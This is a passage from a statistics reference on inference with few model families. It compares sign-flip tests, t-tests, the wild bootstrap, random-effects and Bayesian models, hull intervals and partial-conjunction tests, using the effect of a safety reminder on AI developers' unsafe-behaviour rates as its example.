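The result also depends on which adopter is paired with which non-adopter. Hagemann points out that six treated and six untreated clusters can form 720 sets of pairs, each with its own test. Suppose five adopters have rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and five non-adopters have rates of 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%. Pairing them in order gives five effects of 5 points and a one-sided p-value of 0.031. Pairing the adopter at 50% with the non-adopter at 15%, and the others in order, gives four effects of 15 points, one of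 −35 points, and a p-value of 0.375. The permutation test, which ignores pairs, gives 0.345.

The p-value of 0.031 is valid if the researcher formed the pairs beforehand from information such as company size or model capability, but not if the researcher sorted the developers by their unsafe rates. When no set of pairs is obvious, *Inference with few treated units* proposes running the test on many different pairings and combining the results into one p-value. The same approach works when non-adopters outnumber adopters, with each group containing one adopter and several non-adopters.

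### Comparing changes over time

A developer's own earlier models can be a better comparison than any competitor's models. In what economists call a difference-in-differences design, the researcher measures every developer's rate before and after the adopters introduce the intervention, then compares the average change among adopters with the average change among non-adopters. This removes the effect of any company trait that stays the same, such as a cautious culture. If developers' changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with the 20 points assumed earlier for their rates, the standard error for three adopters and three non-adopters falls from 16.3 points to 4.1.

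The design assumes that, without the intervention, the two groups would have changed by the same amount on average. This is doubtful if developers adopt safety interventions after an embarrassing failure, because a better result is likely to follow an unusually bad one anyway. It is also doubtful if the adopters are improving faster in general. Testing several earlier models from each developer would show whether the groups were already diverging.

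Each developer now has a change that can be positive or negative, but a sign-flip test on the adopters' changes alone cannot distinguish the measure's effect from a general trend towards safer models. Subtracting the non-adopters' average change from each adopter's change removes the trend, but any error in that average then affects every adopter's result. If all the changes are equally variable and there are m non-adopters, the adopters' results have a correlation of 1/(m + 1). With four non-adopters, the correlation is 0.2, and a two-sided 5% sign-flip test on six adopters has a false-positive rate of 11%. *Inference with few treated units* therefore justifies this version of the test for a large number of untreated units. With few non-adopters, a researcher can use a permutation test on the changes, with Hagemann's adjustment if the variances may differ, or pair the developers before flipping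 signs.

If only one developer has adopted the intervention, and it has a long record of earlier models, the researcher can use that developer's models alone. The researcher predicts what each model would have scored without the intervention, then checks whether the prediction error for the newest model is unusually large compared with the earlier errors. With 19 earlier models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. The test requires the errors to behave the same way over time, which is a strong assumption when a developer changes its data, training methods and model size from one release to the next.

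## Other methods and what each assumes instead of symmetry

A researcher who doubts that family effects are symmetric, or who has only five families, can try a method that makes a different assumption. The methods below are for studies that test every family with and without the intervention. The running example is the safety reminder's effect on outside code, for which the sign-flip interval was 12.9 to 65.7 points. (The results for the reminder data and for the invented examples are calculations for this reference.)

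### The t-test on family effects

The t-test divides the average family effect by its standard error, which is estimated from the spread of the effects, and compares the resulting t with Student's t distribution with q − 1 degrees of freedom. For outside code, t is 3.45, the two-sided p-value is about 0.009, and the 95% confidence interval is 12.8 to 64.1 points, almost the same as the sign-flip interval.

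Textbooks derive the t-test for normal observations with equal variances, which model families are unlikely to have. Ibragimov and Müller, in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, rely on a theorem by Bakirov and Székely that removes the need for equal variances. If the effects are independent and normal with a common mean, the false-positive rate of a two-sided 5% test is exactly 5% when all the variances are equal and lower when they differ. The theorem covers two or more families at any significance level up to 8.3%, or up to 10% with 14 or fewer families. It does not cover larger p-values, such as the 0.11 that the t-test gives for tool reuse.

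The theorem also covers mixtures of normal distributions with the same centre, some of which have much heavier tails than the normal. All of these distributions are symmetric, so the t-test still assumes symmetry and adds a stronger assumption about the shape of the distribution.

The t-test can reject with five families because it makes the extra assumption that effects are normally distributed across families. Suppose five families have effects of 12, 15, 18, 20 and 25 points. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.001 and an interval of 11.9 to 24.1 points, while the sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. Under normality, five effects this close together make an average of zero very implausible. But in the skewed population where four families in five gain 5 points and the fifth loses 20, five precisely measured families will all show gains of about 5 points 33% of the time, and the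 t-test will then find a benefit even though the average effect is zero.

The t-test can also miss a benefit when one family gains much more than the others. For six developers (Google, Alibaba, xAI, MiniMax, ByteDance and Moonshot), all the effects on outside code are positive, so the sign-flip p-value is 0.031, but the t-test gives 0.098. Google's effect of 92 points raises the standard deviation so much that t falls. If Google's effect had been 40 points, the t-test's p-value would have been 0.028.

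Canay and colleagues also ran the t-test in their simulations with eight clusters. Its false-positive rate was 5% when the clusters had equal standard deviations but fell to 1.6% in the extreme case where four clusters had almost no noise. The ordinary sign-flip test had a rate of 4.7% in that case.

The two tests were closer in power. With equal variances, the t-test was slightly more powerful. When four clusters had a tenth of the others' standard deviation, the sign-flip test more often detected small effects, those up to about 0.7 of the larger standard deviation. For larger effects the t-test did better, though by a smaller margin. With eight families, whether the effects are skewed matters more than which of the two tests is used.

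*Inference with Few Heterogeneous Clusters* (Ibragimov and Müller, 2016) extends the method to a two-sample t-test, which can compare developers that have adopted an intervention with developers that have not.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

Economists with few clusters often use the wild cluster bootstrap, which also flips signs but starts from one regression on all the data:

1. Fit the regression with the intervention's effect fixed at zero, and keep the residuals (the differences between the actual and fitted outcomes).
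2. For each pattern of signs, multiply all the residuals in a cluster by that cluster's sign and add them back to the fitted outcomes.
3. Fit the full regression to each of these artificial data sets and record the estimated effect.
4. The p-value is the share of patterns whose estimate is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Researchers had used the wild bootstrap with as few as five clusters, although the theory behind it assumed that the number of clusters grows without limit. Canay, Santos and Shaikh, in *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters*, proved that it can be valid with a small, fixed number of clusters if each contains many observations and the clusters are alike in two respects. First, the part of the treatment variable that the control variables do not predict must vary within every cluster. If there are several treatment variables, the variances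 and covariances of these unpredicted parts must also be in the same proportions in every cluster. Second, the control variables must predict treatment in the same way in every cluster.

These conditions restrict the study's design rather than the noise. An experiment meets both if it runs the same prompts in both conditions and gives every family its own baseline. But when such an experiment has equally many runs with and without the reminder in each family, reversing a family's residuals just reverses the sign of its effect. The bootstrap then merely reproduces the sign-flip test, with families weighted by their number of runs, and the p-value for outside code is again 0.004. It also needs at least six families, for the same reason as the sign-flip test.

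The two methods differ when the regression has other control variables, such as the type of prompt, and the mix of prompts varies between families. In simulations of a 10% test with six clusters, Canay and colleagues found false-positive rates of 9.3% to 9.7% when the conditions held. When the conditions did not hold, the rates were 13% to 16% with a separate baseline for each cluster and as high as 33% without one. Dividing the estimate by its standard error, which many analysts do by default, can raise the false-positive rate by up to 1/2^(q−1), where q is the number of families. The increase is at most 3.1 percentage points with six families and 0.8 with eight.

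They also examined a study of China's Great Famine that used data from 19 provinces. One of the quantities that should have been in proportion differed by a factor of more than 80 between Beijing and Tianjin, so they advised caution. In one regression, giving each province its own baseline raised the bootstrap p-value from 0.070 to 0.321. When clusters differ this much, they recommended the sign-flip test, which estimates each cluster's effect separately.

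The wild bootstrap is also a poor choice for comparing adopters with non-adopters, because its conditions are hard to meet if treatment never varies within a cluster. Like the large-sample theory of the other two tests, its theory requires all clusters to share one true effect. For outside code, its justification therefore also has to come from an assumption about the population of true effects.

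### Random-effects models

A random-effects model makes that assumption explicit. It treats the families' true effects as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. With sⱼ again as the standard error of the measured effect xⱼ, the estimate of μ is a weighted average:

μ̂ = Σ wⱼxⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = 1/(τ² + sⱼ²)

The analyst first has to estimate τ. A simple way is to subtract the average sampling variance from the variance of the measured effects and take the square root. For outside code, the difference is 1,116 − 6, so τ is about 33 points. But an estimate from nine developers is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 22 to 64 points even if the effects are normally distributed. With five precisely measured families, the interval would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

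The estimated spread can also be exactly zero when the true spread is not. If six families have a true spread as large as their sampling error, this happens 22% of the time, and the analysis then treats the families as identical. Mandujano Reyes met a similar problem in a simulation with groups of related questions, where the software estimated both sources of variation as zero and, without warning, fitted an ordinary model that left them out.

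Standard random-effects software often computes the interval as μ̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which leaves out the uncertainty in τ. For outside code, this gives an interval of 16.6 to 60.3 points. If the families are precisely measured and their effects are normally distributed, a nominal 5% test built this way has a false-positive rate of 9% with nine families and 12% with five.

The Hartung–Knapp adjustment, named after the statisticians Joachim Hartung and Guido Knapp, makes two changes. It estimates the standard error from how far the effects actually lie from their weighted average,

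SE² = Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − μ̂)² / ((q − 1) Σ wⱼ)

and it replaces 1.96 with the critical value from Student's t distribution with q − 1 degrees of freedom. When τ is much larger than the sampling errors, the weights are nearly equal and the result is the t-test from the start of this section. For outside code, the adjusted interval is therefore 12.8 to 64.1 points again. The adjustment has a weakness with very few families: if their effects happen to be close together, the interval can be narrower than the unadjusted one.

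The model also moves each family's estimate towards the average, with noisier estimates moving further. The estimates for outside code hardly change. For tool reuse, where sampling noise could account for nearly all of the spread, the estimated τ is only 5.6 points, so Google's reduction of 40 points shrinks to 14, and Moonshot's increase of 12 points in unsafe behaviour becomes a reduction of 6. These predictions are sensible if the developers are draws from one normal population. If Moonshot's model responds to reminders in its own way, the revised estimate hides the only warning in the data that reminders might increase unsafe behaviour.

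### Bayesian models and the choice of prior

A Bayesian hierarchical model has the same structure but adds a prior distribution for μ and τ, which expresses what the researcher believed before seeing the data. It gives a probability distribution for each, so the interval for μ accounts for uncertainty about τ. HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits models of this kind to AI evaluation data.

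With few families, the prior for τ strongly affects the result. Suppose five precisely measured families have an average effect of 25 points and a standard deviation of 20. The t-test's interval is 0.2 to 49.8 points. Two researchers analyze the same data using priors for τ that each carry as much information as six earlier families. One expects a standard deviation of about 10 points and gets an interval of 9.5 to 40.5. The other expects about 40 points and gets −8.0 to 58.0. Only the second interval includes zero, so the researchers disagree about whether the intervention could be useless.

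A supposedly uninformative prior does not remove the problem, because there are several to choose from. With precisely measured families, a prior proportional to 1/τ gives the same interval as the t-test. A prior flat in τ widens the interval by 10% with nine families and 32% with five. A prior flat in the variance τ² more than doubles the width of the five-family interval. The 1/τ prior also fails if the effects have any sampling error, because it then puts all its weight on a spread of zero.

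The best source for an informative prior would be the spread of effects in earlier experiments with similar interventions. An estimate of 33 points for the spread of one reminder's effects, based on nine developers, is a start, but the spread for a training method could be very different. Researchers who use a Bayesian model with five or six families should report results under at least two reasonable priors.

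Testing more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem of having few clusters. Nakao and Takemoto used mixed-effects regression to separate the influence of family, size and release date on the safety of 72 models. That is plenty of data for estimating the influence of size and release date, but the general-purpose models come from only seven developers.

### Predicting the tenth developer

The intervals so far are for an average. A company that wants to know what the reminder will do in its own model needs a prediction interval, which adds the spread between families to the uncertainty about the mean. If the effects are normal and s is their standard deviation, the interval is

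average ± t* × s × √(1 + 1/q)

where t* is the critical value from Student's t distribution. For a tenth developer, the 95% prediction interval on outside code runs from −43 to 120 points.

Both ends lie outside the possible range for a model that starts with an unsafe rate above 80%, because the normal distribution isn't limited to rates between 0% and 100%. One remedy is to measure the effect as a change in the log-odds of unsafe behaviour, which has no upper or lower limit, and convert the result back to a rate. For a new model that is unsafe in 90% of cases without the reminder, the interval for its unsafe rate with the reminder is then 0.4% to 99.3%, which is within the limits but excludes almost nothing. A wide interval is appropriate given how much the nine effects differ.

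If the ten effects are exchangeable, the tenth has an 80% chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the first nine, here 1.4 and 92.3 points, even if the effects are not normally distributed. A 95% prediction interval built this way would require 39 developers.

### The range of the estimates as an interval

*The HulC* (Kuchibhotla, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2021) proposes an even simpler confidence interval, the range from the smallest to the largest of several independent estimates. (The name is short for "hull-based confidence", because this range is the convex hull of the estimates.) The method normally splits a data set into batches and computes one estimate from each, but here each model family can serve as a batch.

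The interval misses the true value only if every estimate is too high or every estimate is too low. If each of B independent estimates is equally likely to be too high or too low, the probability of a miss is 2/2^B. Six estimates are therefore enough for a 95% interval and five for a 90% one. With six families, the interval is the same as the sign-flip interval.

Like the six-family sign-flip test, this interval does not need full symmetry. It also allows for a known imbalance. If the probability of an estimate being too high or too low can be as large as ½ + Δ, the probability of a miss is at most

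(½ − Δ)^B + (½ + Δ)^B

Kuchibhotla and colleagues call Δ the median bias and tabulate how many estimates a 95% interval requires:

| Median bias | Larger of the two probabilities | Estimates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 14 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 29 |

In the skewed population, 80% of families have effects above the average, so an interval for the average needs 14 families. The researcher has to know the median bias or assume a limit on it. Kuchibhotla and colleagues also have a version that estimates the bias from subsamples, but nine family effects are too few for that.

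The nine effects on outside code range from 1.4 to 92.3 points. This range is a 95% interval for the population average if no more than about 72% of families have effects on the same side of that average. It is a 99.6% interval for the median effect, which has half of the families on each side by definition. Leaving out the smallest and largest effects gives 2.6 to 83.1 points, a 96% interval for the median. The sign-flip interval is much narrower because it assumes symmetry.

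A researcher with data from the individual runs could also use this method for a claim about the nine developers alone. They would split the 371 tasks at random into six batches and compute the average effect across the nine developers in each batch. The range from the lowest to the highest of these six averages would be a roughly 97% confidence interval for the average effect over all tasks of that kind. All nine developers' results on a task would stay in the same batch, so testing every model on the same tasks would not invalidate the interval.

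### Counting the families that improved

Sometimes the most useful claim is a count, such as "the reminder worked in at least seven of these nine developers". In 2008 Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller introduced tests for claims of this form, called partial-conjunction tests. They use the evidence within each family, so they require no symmetry across families and no population of families. To test whether the intervention helped in at least u of q families:

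1. Compute a one-sided p-value for each family from its own runs.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Take the u-th smallest and multiply it by q − u + 1.

For outside code, six developers have p-values that are practically zero. The other three, treating the tasks as independent, are:

| Developer | Effect (points) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 16.58 | 0.0000001 |
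| ByteDance | 2.57 | 0.068 |
| Moonshot | 1.42 | 0.28 |

The seventh smallest p-value is MiniMax's. Multiplying it by three gives about 0.0000004, which is very strong evidence that the reminder helped in at least seven of the nine developers. For at least eight, the p-value is 2 × 0.068, or 0.14. Fisher's method of combining p-values, which is often more powerful but requires the families to be independent, gives 0.09.

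The multiplication by three is a Bonferroni correction. If the reminder helped in at most six developers, then at least three had no benefit. The seventh smallest p-value can be tiny only if at least one of those three has a tiny p-value by chance. The correction limits the probability of this to 5%, even if the p-values are correlated. If more than three developers had no benefit, more than one of them would need a tiny p-value, and the same limit holds.

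The researcher can test "at least one", then "at least two", and so on, stopping at the first non-significant result, so they don't have to choose the number seven in advance. If the reminder helped in k developers, the researcher can overstate the count only by wrongly rejecting one particular true hypothesis, that it helped in fewer than k + 1, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

A similar test can show that the benefit was large enough to matter. To test whether unsafe behaviour fell by more than 9 points, the researcher subtracts 9 from each effect before computing the p-values. The result for seven developers is still significant (p = 0.025). This stricter test also allows for a judge model that overstates the reminder's benefit by a few points in every family.

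The weak point is the assumption that the tasks are independent, since many of the 371 may resemble one another. The count may also be inexact, because some percentages in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* do not correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 371. But the basic claim about seven developers would still be statistically significant even if the tasks carried only as much information as 64 independent ones.

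For tool reuse, the same procedure supports the much smaller claim that the reminder helped for at least one developer. Google's unsafe runs fell from 14 of 25 to 4 of 25, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0036 in Fisher's exact test, or 0.032 after multiplying by nine. No other developer's result is close to significant.

### Which method supports which claim

The table's last column gives the smallest number of families with which each method can produce a two-sided result at the 5% level or a finite 95% interval. The partial-conjunction test is one-sided. The methods for a wider population require independent families.

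| Claim | Method | Main assumption | Fewest families |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average effect in a wider population is not zero | Sign-flip test | Effects are symmetric about zero if their average is zero | 6 |
| The same | t-test | Effects are normal, possibly with unequal variances | 2 |
| The same, adjusted for other variables in one regression | Wild cluster bootstrap | Symmetry, plus similar treatment and control variables in every family | 6 |
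| The population average and spread have particular values | Random-effects model with Hartung–Knapp adjustment | True effects are normal | 2, but the spread is very uncertain below about 10 |
| The same | Bayesian hierarchical model | True effects are normal and the prior is reasonable | No fixed minimum, but the prior matters greatly with 5 |
| The typical (median) effect lies in a given range | Convex-hull interval | Each effect is equally likely to be above or below the target | 6 |
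| The next family's effect will lie in a given range | Normal prediction interval | All families come from one normal population | 2 |
| The same | Range of earlier effects | Old and new families are exchangeable | 39 |
| The average effect in the tested families is not zero | Within-family standard errors | Runs are independent, or the analysis accounts for their dependence | 1 |
| The intervention helped in at least u of the tested families | Partial-conjunction test | Each family's own p-value is valid | u |
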